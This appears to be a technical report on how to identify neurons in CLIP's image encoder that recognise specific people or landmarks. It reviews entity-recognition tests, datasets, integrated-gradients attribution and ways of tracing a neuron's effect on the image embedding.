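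*WikiCLIP* (Ning, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model to link pictures to Wikipedia entries, suggests a systematic way to find close rivals. It uses CLIP's image encoder to group similar-looking pictures, then creates difficult wrong answers by pairing one entity's picture with the description of another entity from the same group. A researcher could similarly pick the people whose photographs have embeddings closest to Merkel's. The rivals should also be people CLIP can name, since the vector for an unfamiliar name may be too vague to compete with Merkel's. The researcher should choose them before looking at any neuron scores, to avoid settling on the rival that makes a favourite neuron look best.

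### Why researchers average prompts

The text vector for a name also depends on the sentence around it. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* puts class names in sentences because a word on its own can be ambiguous, like "crane" (a bird or a machine), and because few captions in CLIP's training data were a single word. On ImageNet, the template "A photo of a ..." raised accuracy by 1.3% over the bare class name. Averaging the text vectors from 80 different templates raised it by another 3.5%.

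Averaging also makes neuron scores less dependent on wording. Let $t_{M,n}$ be the vector for Merkel's name in template $n$, scaled to length 1. The averaged vector is

$$\bar t_M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} t_{M,n}$$

The dot product of a picture's vector with $\bar t_M$ is the average of its dot products with the separate prompts. So, apart from a rescaling for each name, a neuron's effect on the averaged score is the average of its effects on the individual scores. Averaging removes most of the score of a neuron that only matters for "a black and white photo of Angela Merkel", but preserves the score of one that matters for every wording.

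*Towards Identity-Aware Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2024) used this technique for people, with templates such as "An image with ..." and "The famous ...". If the score is a margin, all the candidates should have the same templates, so that whatever a template adds to every name roughly cancels out. Describing the candidates as "the politician Angela Merkel" and "the singer Adele" would again confuse each person with her profession.

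### Does CLIP know the entity?

A ranking of neurons will have a top neuron even if CLIP can't recognise the person, in which case there is no recognition to explain. The first step is therefore to check that CLIP can recognise them. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) introduced such a check, but used it to find out whether someone's photographs were in a model's training data.

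Hintersdorf and colleagues' test uses up to 30 photographs of a person, 1,000 possible names and 21 prompt templates. For each template, CLIP picks a name for every photograph, and the most frequent name becomes the template's answer. A person passes if at least one template gives the right name. The researchers tried this on three CLIP models trained on 400 million captioned pictures, using people who appeared in the captions fewer than 300 times. At least 69% of these people passed. None of the eight people who were absent from the captions passed, but so small a group is weak evidence that the test never makes a false identification.

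A more controlled experiment gave similar results. The researchers trained their own CLIP models on about 2.8 million pictures, after adding a set number of captioned photographs of each of 100 people. With 75 photographs per person, more than 95% of these people passed, compared with fewer than 1.8% of another 100 people who were not in the data. Even with one photograph per person, 24.9% passed in a ViT-B/32 model. CLIP may therefore recognise quite obscure people, so a neuron study need not be limited to world leaders. The study should use a stricter test, though, because someone who passes with only one template out of 21 could easily fail with the averaged prompt that the neuron score relies on.

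A pass or fail also hides how close CLIP came. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Boundaries of Vision Prior Knowledge in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, propose a graded measure. For each picture of an entity $e$, they sort all the candidate names by cosine similarity and note the position of the right one. They then average the positions over the entity's $m$ pictures:

$$\mathrm{Rank}_e = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{rank}\big(\cos(I_e^{(i)}, T_e)\big)$$

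$T_e$ is the text for the right entity, and the best possible value is 1. A single bad picture can raise this average a lot. If the right name ranks first for nine pictures and 10,000th for the tenth, the average rank is about 1,001, so it helps to report the median as well.

Liang and colleagues used the measure to study vision-language models built like LLaVA. They combined three image encoders with three language models and asked questions about the entities in pictures. To isolate visual recognition, they kept only questions that the language model answered correctly when given the entity's name instead of the picture, and they removed questions it could answer without either. With CLIP and the language model Vicuna, accuracy was 87% lower for entities with a rank above 3,000 than for those below 500. It was 100% lower with Llama 3.1 but only 21% lower with Qwen2.5, so the size of the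 effect depends heavily on the language model.

With CLIP and Vicuna, accuracy held up until a rank of about 3,000 and then dropped sharply. Fine-tuning the language model on questions and answers did not prevent this drop. Training the image encoder to match pictures with entity names, and then fine-tuning the whole model, gave the best results in six of the nine combinations. In one case, a Portuguese synagogue moved from rank 516 to rank 10, and the model then answered a question about it correctly.

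These results suggest that an image encoder can carry useful information about an entity that CLIP would never name correctly. A rank of 500 means that, on average, CLIP scores 499 other names as better matches for the picture. If the score is based on CLIP's choice of name, the correct name should rank first or close to first. Entities with worse ranks are useful for comparison, because a neuron that matters for recognition should matter less when CLIP fails to recognise the entity.

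### Collections of named entities

*Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) introduced PopVQA, a dataset of 15,395 pairs of entities and pictures. About 64% of the entities are celebrities, and the rest are landmarks, paintings and brand logos. Cohen and colleagues separate recognition from question answering by first asking a model to name the subject of each picture. They ask for facts about the subject, such as a person's spouse, only if the name is right. They ask each question twice, once with the picture and once with the name in the text.

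LLaVA-1.5-7B named 925 of the entities. It answered 45.3% of the factual questions about these entities correctly when given the name, but 27.6% when given the picture. A wrong answer about someone's spouse is therefore poor evidence that the model failed to recognise the face. A neuron score for recognition should use the name as its output.

Cohen and colleagues also tested how much of the recognition happens after the image encoder. In a version of LLaVA that uses CLIP, they kept the picture's representation fixed from the start of the language model up to layer 20. Later parts of the text could still draw on it, but the language model could not refine it. The model still named over 30% of the entities it had recognised before, so for at least those entities, CLIP's output already contained enough information to identify them.

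The OVEN benchmark covers many more kinds of things. *Open-domain Visual Entity Recognition* (2023) built it by linking the labels of 14 existing datasets to 20,549 Wikipedia entries, with all 6.06 million English entries as possible answers. Each picture comes with a question that sets the level of detail, such as "What is the model of the car?", because a picture of a car in front of a tree could otherwise have several right answers. Plain CLIP (ViT-L/14) scored 5.6% and 4.9% on the two halves of the main test set. *WikiCLIP* reached 28.5% on entities absent from its fine-tuning data, up from a previous best of 25.1%, so the task remains difficult even for specialised models.

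OVEN's entities include plant species and car models, which are categories as this report defines them. OVEN is a good source of landmarks because one of its 14 datasets is Google Landmarks, but none of the 14 is a collection of celebrity faces. PopVQA is better for people, but it pairs each entity with one image, and a neuron study needs many images of each entity.

### Choosing the pictures

The pictures of one entity should have as little in common as possible apart from the entity. A person should appear in different poses, clothes, lighting and places and at different ages, and a landmark should appear from different angles and in different seasons and times of day. Cohen and colleagues warn that a fan in a team's shirt could be mistaken for a football player, so shirts can distort a neuron score, as can flags behind a politician. The rivals' pictures need the same variety, and some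 should share the target's usual settings.

Pictures with a visible name, such as campaign posters, name plates and television captions, should go into a separate set, because printed names can activate the same neurons as faces. Small lettering is easy to miss by eye, so running text-recognition software over the collection can also help.

In the models that Hintersdorf and colleagues trained, identification improved little beyond about 20 photographs per person. Ranking tens of thousands of neurons may well need more. The researcher also has to decide how to combine the scores from different photographs. *Contrastive Concept Importance* uses both the mean of the signed scores and the mean of their absolute values. If a neuron adds 1.5 to Merkel's margin on half the photographs and subtracts 1.5 on the other half, its signed mean is 0 and its absolute mean is 1.5. Such a neuron affects the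 choice of name but does not consistently support Merkel's, and it may be responding to the setting.

Finally, a researcher must set aside some photographs for testing and not use them to choose the neurons. Among 36,864 neurons, a few will score well on any 20 photographs by chance, and only new photographs can reveal which ones. With 30 photographs, for example, a researcher could rank the neurons on 20 and test them on the other 10. Photographs from the same event should go into the same group, because two shots taken seconds apart share the clothes, lighting and background, so one is hardly a new test of neurons chosen using the other.

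## How do integrated gradients score a neuron?

Integrated gradients score a neuron by how much the chosen output changes as the neuron's activation moves from a baseline, usually zero, to its actual value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in 2017 to find which parts of an input, such as pixels, matter to a model's answer. Dai and colleagues applied it to neurons in BERT and called this knowledge attribution.

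### The formula

Let $\bar w$ be a neuron's activation on some prompt. Let $P(w)$ be the probability that BERT gives the right answer when the researcher fixes this neuron at $w$ and lets the model compute everything else as usual. The neuron's score is

$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar w \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar w)\, d\alpha$$

$P'$ is the gradient of this probability with respect to the activation. The number $\alpha$ runs from 0, where the neuron is off, to 1, where it has its actual value. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral by a sum over $m = 20$ evenly spaced steps:

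$$\mathrm{Attr} \approx \frac{\bar w}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} P'\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\,\bar w\right)$$

If only one neuron varies, the integral has a simple exact value. By the chain rule, $\bar w P'(\alpha \bar w)$ is the rate at which $P(\alpha \bar w)$ changes with $\alpha$, and adding up that rate from 0 to 1 gives the total change:

$$\mathrm{Attr} = P(\bar w) - P(0)$$

The score is therefore the drop in probability caused by setting the neuron to zero. Running the model twice, once with the neuron intact and once with it set to zero, gives the same number and requires no gradients.

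A single gradient can underestimate a neuron's effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that the output is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(2w-3)$, where $w$ is the neuron's activation and the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. At $w = 3$ the output is 0.953, and at $w = 0$ it would be 0.047, so integrated gradients give the neuron a score of about 0.91, the difference between the two. Gradient times activation, which takes less compute, uses only the gradient at $w = 3$. The curve is nearly flat there, with a gradient of 0.09, so the score is only 0.27. The output has saturated, which means that small changes in the activation hardly affect it, although removing the neuron would.

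| Steps in the sum | Score in the invented example |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.271 |
| 2 | 0.886 |
| 5 | 0.895 |
| 20 | 0.905 |
| Exact integral | 0.905 |

With one step, the sum equals the gradient times the activation. Two steps already work well here, but only because the extra step happens to fall on the steepest part of the curve.

Sato and Takagi used gradient times activation for the second stage of their filter, so they may have discarded some neurons whose effect had saturated. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) warns that a related gradient shortcut can give low scores to components that matter. It uses integrated gradients to find important neurons in models that rank search results, but notes that the scores don't show what a neuron does.

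Starting from zero also has the drawback that a neuron with an activation of zero always scores zero, because $\bar w$ multiplies everything else. For example, a neuron that pushes CLIP towards Ursula von der Leyen's name might have zero activation on photographs of Angela Merkel. Its inactivity helps CLIP choose Merkel, but the neuron still scores zero.

### One neuron or a whole layer?

Dai and colleagues' equations vary one neuron at a time, but their running time suggests that their code does not. Their BERT model has 36,864 MLP neurons, so taking twenty steps for each neuron on nine prompts would require about 6.6 million gradient computations. Finishing in the 13.3 seconds they report per fact would mean roughly 500,000 computations a second, which is implausible for the graphics cards they used.

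If the code scales all 3,072 neurons of a layer together, each computation yields a gradient for every neuron in the layer. The total then falls to 2,160 (12 layers, 20 steps and nine prompts), which fits the reported time easily. The layer version is a standard form of the method. *Interpretability*, a post on integrated gradients, defines it as a straight path from a baseline vector to the layer's actual activation vector. The score of neuron $i$ becomes

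$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = \bar w_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P}{\partial w_i}(\alpha \bar w_1, \ldots, \alpha \bar w_n)\, d\alpha$$

These scores add up to the effect of setting the whole layer to zero. But a neuron's score no longer equals the effect of removing that neuron alone, because the other neurons change at the same time.

Two invented models with two neurons each, $u$ and $v$, show the difference. Both neurons have an activation of 3. In the first model, the output is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(2u+2v-3)$, and either neuron is enough to keep it high. In the second, the output is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(2u+2v-9)$, and both neurons are needed to keep it high.

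| Invented model | Output | One neuron off | Both off | Score per neuron, scaled alone | Score per neuron, scaled together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either neuron is enough | 0.9999 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Both are needed | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.0001 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

Scaling the neurons together gives the same score in both models, so the score doesn't show whether a neuron is spare or essential. Scaling them separately does show this, but it gives the spare pair very low scores, even though the output collapses when both are removed. This matters for CLIP, where Gandelsman and colleagues found many neurons encoding the same concept. A layer-wide path is better for finding candidates, while a single-neuron path is better for learning what removing one of them would do.

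### From scores to knowledge neurons

Each prompt gives 36,864 scores, and Dai and colleagues reduced them to a handful of neurons per fact in four steps:

1. Collect several differently worded prompts for the same fact. They used a dataset called ParaRel, with 8.63 templates per relation on average.
2. Score every neuron on each prompt, at the position of the missing word.
3. On each prompt, keep the neurons whose score exceeds 20% of the highest score.
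4. Keep only the neurons that pass on more than a certain share of the prompts. The share started at 70% for each relation, and the researchers moved it by five percentage points at a time until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five.

The last step should remove neurons that respond to a particular word or sentence structure, since the prompts express the same fact in different ways. But it can keep neurons that respond to something else that comes with the fact. For example, a neuron that helps BERT answer with any city would score highly on every prompt about the capital of Ireland.

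Dai and colleagues ran this procedure on 27,738 facts from 34 relations. For comparison, they repeated it with the neuron's activation as its score.

| Result in BERT | Knowledge attribution | Activation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
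| Change in the right answer's probability when the neurons are set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change when their activations are doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The researchers tuned the procedure to return between two and five neurons per fact, so the figure of about four reflects that choice rather than a property of BERT. The overlap between facts is more informative. Selecting neurons by activation mostly found ones that facts have in common, whereas selecting them by attribution found ones that facts with different relations almost never share. But two facts with the same relation share nearly a third of the neurons found by attribution, so some of those neurons probably help with the relation in general.

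The changes in probability are relative, so a drop of 29% would take a probability of 0.50 to about 0.35. We would expect a drop if the score itself measures the effect of zeroing a neuron, so the results for doubling are stronger evidence, as is a test on new sentences from the web. In that test, the selected neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on sentences containing both halves of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.019 on sentences selected for the first half only.

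The average activation of the neurons for Dublin also differed between sentences that name both Dublin and Ireland. It was 5.77 on a sentence calling Dublin the capital and largest city of Ireland, but 1.27 on one calling it perhaps the country's most iconic destination. The neurons seem to respond to the statement that Dublin is the capital, not just to the two names appearing together.

Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts by editing the value vectors of about four neurons. BERT's answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended new answer in 34.4%. Editing the same number of random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one.

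Later work casts doubt on whether such neurons hold knowledge. A University of Toronto page on the "Knowledge Neuron Thesis" reports that linguistic tasks, which involve no facts about the world, localise to neurons in similar patterns, and that editing the neurons changes probabilities considerably but does not change the model's prediction.

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) applied knowledge attribution to the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, using 20 prompts. On average, 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring neurons for a prompt belonged to a group of 27 general-purpose neurons, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of those 27 were among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points. Balogh concludes that these neurons regulate the model's answers but don't store the facts, which reach the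 last layer through attention.

This increase is puzzling, because a positive score from the single-neuron formula means that removing the neuron lowers the probability. Removing 20 such neurons together can raise it only if they interact. The scores may instead come from scaling the whole layer, or the ranking may ignore the scores' signs. The study is small and covers one layer, and Balogh leaves open whether the neurons in BERT work in the same way. But it shows that a candidate neuron for one fact needs checking against other facts as well as across prompts.

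### Knowledge attribution in vision transformers

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, applied the method to image classifiers. They scored hidden units in the MLP layers by their effect on the probability of the correct ImageNet class, which is a category rather than a named entity. They used three ordinary vision transformers (ViT-B-16, ViT-B-32 and ViT-L-32) and MAE-B-16, which has the same structure as ViT-B-16 but was first trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

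They started with Dai and colleagues' formula, used 20 steps, and kept the five highest-scoring neurons for each picture. These neurons were distributed across the layers of ViT-B-16 in almost the reverse of the pattern in MAE-B-16. Training alone can apparently change where the top neurons are, so neither model is a reliable guide to where they are in CLIP. Their location also varies in language models. Most knowledge neurons in BERT were in the top layers, but the neurons that Yona and colleagues selected by activation for Donald Trump and Barack Obama were in layers 1 and 2.

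Wang and colleagues argue that single-neuron scores miss how information travels through the network. They therefore looked for a path with one neuron in every layer. They start at the first layer, pick the neuron with the highest score, keep it, and then pick the neuron in the next layer that gives the highest joint score with those already chosen. For a path of $N$ neurons, with $F$ as the probability of the right class, the joint score is

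$$\mathrm{JAS} = \Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bar w_n\Big)\int_0^1 \sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_l}(\alpha\bar w_1,\ldots,\alpha\bar w_N)\, d\alpha$$

As printed, the formula multiplies the sum of all the activations by the sum of all the gradients, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing the path. To do that, it would have to multiply each neuron's activation by its own gradient and then add the products. In an invented example, two neurons have activations of 3 and 1 and constant gradients of 0.1 and 0.2. Removing both lowers the output by 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.5, but their joint score is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. Adding a third neuron with an activation of 4 and no effect on the output doubles the score to 2.4. The reported score for ViT-L-32 is 1.0086, which can't be a change in probability because that is at most 1.

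The removal test doesn't depend on whether this formula measures a true joint effect. Wang and colleagues set the neurons on each picture's path to zero and measured the change in accuracy. They did the same with the most active neuron in each layer and with the neurons picked by Influence Pattern, an earlier method that integrates gradients as the input picture goes from all zeros to its actual values.

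| Model | Most active neurons | Influence Pattern | Neuron path |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | +0.07 points | −0.50 | −2.40 |
| ViT-B-32 | −0.15 | −1.24 | −3.81 |
| ViT-L-32 | +0.16 | −1.41 | −5.28 |
| MAE-B-16 | −2.80 | −15.67 | −26.50 |

Removing a dozen neurons out of 36,864 can therefore do measurable damage in an image model if a researcher chooses them by their effect on the output. Removing neurons chosen by activation does almost none in three of the four models. MAE-B-16 had by far the lowest joint score, 0.0095, and by far the largest loss, so joint scores are of little use for comparing models. The experiment also leaves out the neurons that Dai and colleagues' original formula would pick, so it doesn't show that paths are better than single-neuron scores.

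Doubling the activations on the path raised accuracy by 2.04 to 7.28 points. The researchers used each picture's correct label to find its path, so doubling the activations pushed the model towards that label, which makes the gain less impressive.

A pruning experiment has a similar weakness. For each class, Wang and colleagues used attribution on 40 pictures to choose five neurons per layer, set all the others to zero, and tested the model on ten more pictures of the same class. Accuracy was 54.1%, but choosing the neurons required knowing the correct class. Keeping the five most active neurons per layer instead gave 53.2%, so attribution had almost no advantage in this test.

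### Scoring neurons for one person in CLIP

Integrated gradients work on CLIP if the text stays fixed, because the similarity between the picture and the text is then a function of the picture alone. *Understanding the Vulnerability of CLIP to Image Compression* (2023) took this approach to score the input picture, and a researcher can do the same for neurons. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) calls the method inapplicable to models with two encoders, because the similarity arises from interactions between the picture and the text. That is a problem for scoring pairs of words and image patches, but not for scoring neurons with the text fixed.

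Adapted to CLIP, the procedure for Merkel could look like this:

1. Compute the text vectors for her name and several close rivals once, and use her average margin over the rivals as the output $f$.
2. Choose a baseline activation $b_i$ for each neuron $i$.
3. For each photograph, record the neuron's activation $w_{i,t}$ on every token $t$. Move all these activations together from the baseline to their actual values in 20 steps, and compute the gradient of $f$ at each step.
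4. Multiply each token's average gradient by its distance from the baseline, and add up the results over the tokens.
5. Average the scores over the photographs, and keep neurons that score high on most of them.
6. Repeat the procedure for other people, and drop neurons that score high for many of them.
7. Test the remaining neurons on new photographs.

As a formula, steps 3 and 4 are

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i(I) = \sum_t (w_{i,t}-b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_{i,t}}\, d\alpha$$

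where the gradient is taken with neuron $i$ at $b_i + \alpha(w_{i,t}-b_i)$ on every token. If only this neuron varies, the score equals the drop in Merkel's margin when the researcher sets the neuron to $b_i$ everywhere in the picture. That is why all the tokens should move together. Scoring each token on a separate path and adding up the results would generally give a different number, because the effect of one patch can depend on the others.

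The sum includes the patch tokens because neurons in earlier blocks may affect the embedding through them. In the last block, however, only the neurons' activations on the class token can affect the embedding. In ViT-B/16, these are 3,072 of the last MLP layer's 605,184 activations per picture. The gradients for the other activations, on the patch tokens, must be exactly zero, so checking them can reveal errors in the code.

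Gradient times activation should also work fairly well for neurons in the last block, because the only nonlinear steps between their activations and the margin are the final layer normalisation, which *From What to How* (2025) describes, and the scaling to unit length. In earlier blocks, a neuron's effect also passes through later attention and MLP layers, where saturation is more likely.

The baseline determines what a score means. *Truth Neurons* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for a general baseline. The baseline can be zero or, for example, the neuron's average activation on photographs of other people. In an invented example, a neuron has an activation of 4.0 on Merkel, averages 3.9 on other people, and adds 0.5 to her margin per unit of activation. It scores 2.0 from a baseline of zero and 0.05 from a baseline of 3.9. The second score is a better measure of how much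 the neuron distinguishes Merkel from other people. Researchers must also choose a value when they test a neuron by replacing its activation.

For step 5, a researcher could borrow the thresholds that Dai and colleagues tuned for BERT, but photographs vary so much that requiring a neuron to appear for 70% of them might leave no neurons. For step 6, a researcher could start from the rule in Dai and colleagues' fact-editing experiments, where they only edited neurons that appeared for fewer than 10% of the facts with the same relation. The equivalent here would be to keep only neurons that appear for fewer than 10% of other politicians.

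The statistical method in *Truth Neurons* is also a good one to follow. Li and colleagues looked for neurons that help language models pick the true answer from two options. They kept only questions the model answered correctly, and subtracted each neuron's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one. They selected neurons on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, correcting for the number of tests. With 36,864 neurons, this correction would lower the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0000014, so it helps to shorten the list before testing.

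In Llama-3.1-8B, setting 37 selected neurons to zero cut accuracy from 62.15% to 43.31%, while removing random neurons left it at 62.10%. The effect was much smaller in OLMo-2-7B, where zeroing 655 neurons cut accuracy from 50.76% to 49.38%, but that model was already barely better than guessing.

### What it would cost

The number of passes through the image encoder depends mostly on how many neurons the researcher scales at once. The table is for ViT-B/16 with 30 photographs and 20 steps.

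| Method | Passes | Gradients needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Scale each neuron separately | 22.1 million | Yes |
| Set each neuron to the baseline | 1.1 million | No |
| Scale a whole layer together | 7,200 | Yes |
| Gradient times activation | 30 | Yes |

Scaling each neuron separately is never worth it, since the second method gives the same scores with a twentieth of the passes. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* says that existing attribution methods struggle at the level of neurons because they require too much computation. For CLIP, a sensible compromise is to scale whole layers first, shortlist the 300 highest-scoring neurons, and then set each of those to the baseline separately, which takes another 9,000 passes. The second stage would also distinguish spare neurons from essential ones.

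Finding knowledge neurons requires measuring how a neuron affects the output, which ready-made software may not do. For example, the NeuronIntegratedGradients function in the software library Captum instead measures how parts of the input affect a chosen neuron.

### Has anyone run it on CLIP?

Apparently not for named entities: searches of arXiv in October 2026 turned up no such study.

Several studies come close. *From What to How* computes attribution scores inside CLIP for individual pictures, but it scores features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from the activations, not neurons. Wang and colleagues scored neurons in image classifiers, and Sato and Takagi scored them in a language model that receives an image encoder's output. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues examined CLIP's image encoder, but ranked its units by entropy, which measures how selectively they respond, not how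 they affect the output. *SPARC* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical "neuron-level theory" of how incomplete pictures weaken CLIP's responses, but doesn't identify neurons for particular people.

A public reimplementation of Dai and colleagues' method, *knowledge neurons*, lists only language models: two versions of BERT, GPT-2 and three sizes of GPT-Neo. A researcher using it on CLIP would have to replace the probability of a missing word with a margin between names and add the sum over image tokens.

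## How can a neuron's contribution be traced to the image embedding?

Integrated gradients measure how much a neuron changes CLIP's output, but they don't show how the neuron's signal reaches the output. Other methods trace that signal. They can do this in CLIP's vision transformers because every layer adds its output to the residual stream, which makes the image embedding a sum of many vectors, some of them from single neurons. These vectors lie in the same space as the text vectors, so a researcher can compare a neuron's part of the embedding with the vector for "Angela Merkel" and see whether it moves the embedding towards her name.

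### The embedding as a sum

CLIP computes the embedding from the class token's final vector, $x$. In ViT-B/16, $x$ is the token's starting value plus whatever the 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers have added to it. Splitting each MLP layer into its neurons gives

$$x = x_{\text{start}} + \sum_{l} A_l + \sum_{l}\sum_{n} p_{l,n}\,v_{l,n} + \text{constants}$$

Here $A_l$ is what attention layer $l$ adds to the class token, $p_{l,n}$ is the activation of neuron $n$ in layer $l$ on the class token, and $v_{l,n}$ is that neuron's value vector.

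If CLIP multiplied $x$ directly by its projection matrix $P$, every term would become a separate piece of the embedding. But CLIP first applies a final layer normalisation:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are vectors that CLIP learned, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Subtracting the mean still leaves a sum with one part for each term, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Dividing by $\sigma$ is harder to handle term by term, because $\sigma$ depends on all the terms together. But for a given picture $\sigma$ is a single number, so a researcher can record it and divide every term by it.

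Mao and colleagues use this fact to prove an exact formula for how much the neurons' activations on the class token contribute to any similarity. Let $t$ be a name vector of length 1, and let $\hat z$ be the embedding before CLIP scales it to length 1. Then

$$\cos(I,t) = \frac{\sum_n p_n(I)\,(t\cdot \xi_n)}{\sigma(I)\,\lVert \hat z(I)\rVert} + \text{rest}, \qquad \xi_n = P\big(\gamma \odot (v_n - \bar v_n)\big)$$

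where $\bar v_n$ is the average of the entries of $v_n$. The vector $\xi_n$ depends only on the model's weights, so $t \cdot \xi_n$ needs computing only once for each neuron and name. The rest consists of the attention layers' outputs, the constants and any neurons the researcher leaves out of the sum. The formula also works with the difference between two name vectors in place of $t$, and then gives each neuron's share of the gap between the two cosines.

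The formula is exact because it divides up a similarity that CLIP has already computed. It doesn't predict what would happen without the neuron, since $\sigma$ and the length of the embedding would then change. In an invented example, the embedding has length 10 and a component of 3 along Merkel's name, so the cosine is 0.30. One neuron supplies a component of 4 in a direction perpendicular to her name, to which nothing else in the model contributes. Its share of the cosine is zero, but without it the embedding's length would fall to about 9.17 and the cosine would rise to 0.327. If the neuron's direction is also perpendicular to the other names, their cosines would grow by the same 9%, so the order of the names would stay the same but the margins between them would widen.

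The formula also covers only activations on the class token. If a neuron responds to Merkel's face on a patch, its signal arrives through a later attention layer, so the formula counts it as part of the rest and not as the neuron's contribution. This is a serious limit when looking for neurons that recognise a face. It matters less for the theory about partly hidden pictures for which Mao and colleagues developed the formula.

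### Direct, indirect and second-order effects

Gandelsman and colleagues compare three ways of defining a neuron's effect on the embedding:

- The direct effect is what the neuron adds to the class token and, through the final normalisation and projection, to the embedding. The exact formula above measures this.
- The indirect effect is the total change in the embedding when a researcher replaces the neuron's activation on each token with its average for that token. Despite its name, it includes the direct route as well as all the routes through later layers.
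- The second-order effect is what the neuron adds to the embedding by way of later attention heads, which copy its output from any token into the class token.

A neuron in the ninth of ViT-B/16's 12 blocks may be active on the patches showing Merkel's face but not on the class token. Its direct effect is then zero, because CLIP discards the patch tokens at the end. Its second-order effect can still be large if heads in the last three blocks attend to her face. Its indirect effect includes the second-order effect and any changes the neuron causes in later neurons and in where later heads attend.

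For neuron $n$ in layer $l$, the second-order effect is

$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_{l'=l+1}^{L}\;\sum_{h=1}^{H}\;\sum_{i=0}^{K} \big(p_{n,i}(I)\,a_i^{l',h}(I)\big)\,\big(P\,W^{l',h}\,v_n\big)$$

The three sums run over the later layers, the heads in each layer, and the tokens, with the class token as number 0. The first bracket depends on the image and is the neuron's activation on token $i$ multiplied by the attention weight $a_i^{l',h}$, which is how much the class token attends to that token in that head. The second bracket is a fixed vector. It is the neuron's value vector $v_n$, transformed by the matrix $W^{l',h}$ that the head applies to what it copies, and then projected into the embedding space.

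Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3.0 on a face patch and 5.0 on a background patch, and one head gives these patches attention weights of 0.20 and 0.01. The face then contributes 0.60 times the fixed vector and the background 0.05 times. The neuron activates most on the background, but nearly all of its effect through this head comes from the face. The formula uses CLIP's own weighting of the patches instead of an arbitrary choice between the neuron's mean and maximum activation.

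The printed formula leaves out the normalisation layer before each attention layer and the one at the end, but Gandelsman and colleagues included them in all their experiments. Each of these layers rescales the neuron's contribution and adds an offset, which the researchers split equally among the neurons that can add to the layer's input. The offsets are mostly constant across pictures, so measuring effects relative to an average removes them.

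The second-order formula omits some of the routes by which a neuron can affect the image embedding. A neuron can change where later heads attend, and it can switch later neurons on or off. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse either effect. The formula also omits signals that one attention layer moves from patch to patch before another moves them into the class token. A neuron in the last block has no second-order effect because no attention layer follows it, so it can affect the embedding only directly.

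### Why direct and indirect effects revealed little

Gandelsman and colleagues ran most of their experiments on OpenAI's ViT-B/32. They computed averages on about 5,000 images from ImageNet's training set and measured how well CLIP classified ImageNet's validation images. They repeated the main experiments on a ViT-L/14 that another group had trained on the public LAION dataset, but used only a tenth of the validation images.

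Direct effects were of little use because the MLP layers' direct effects are almost the same for every picture, as earlier work by Gandelsman found. A constant contribution can favour one name over another across all pictures, but it can't help CLIP tell a photograph of Merkel from one of somebody else. Most of the direct contributions that matter come from the late attention layers.

Indirect effects have a different weakness, since the rest of the network can compensate for a missing neuron, which researchers call self-repair. To see how much of the neurons' contribution this hides, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the effects of all layer 9 neurons with their averages, once for indirect effects and once for second-order effects.

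| Layer 9 of ViT-B/32 | Indirect effects | Second-order effects |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet after the replacement | 52.3% | 29.6% |
| Share of the variation in a neuron's effect that lies along one direction | 11.0% | 48.2% |

The lower accuracy in the second column shows how much information passes from these neurons through later attention, but not what CLIP would lose if the neurons stopped working. In the second-order test, the researchers removed the neurons' contributions from the embedding but left the later layers' computation unchanged, so those layers could not compensate. Second-order effects therefore measure what a neuron normally contributes, while the effect of deleting it should be closer to the indirect effect.

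### Where and when neurons act

The second-order effects were strongest in layers 8 to 10 of ViT-B/32, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects (9 to 11). This fits the idea that late attention heads collect what the neurons have computed. In ViT-L/14, the largest drop in accuracy was smaller and the effects were spread over more layers. A search for entity neurons could reasonably start in the late middle layers, but these results come from ImageNet's categories and may not hold for faces.

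Gandelsman and colleagues also found that each neuron matters on fewer than 2% of pictures. For each neuron, they ranked the pictures by the size of its second-order effect. Accuracy barely changed when they kept the effect on the highest-ranked pictures and used its average everywhere else, but it dropped substantially when they instead replaced the effect only on the 100 pictures where it was largest. The pattern was the same on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's objects.

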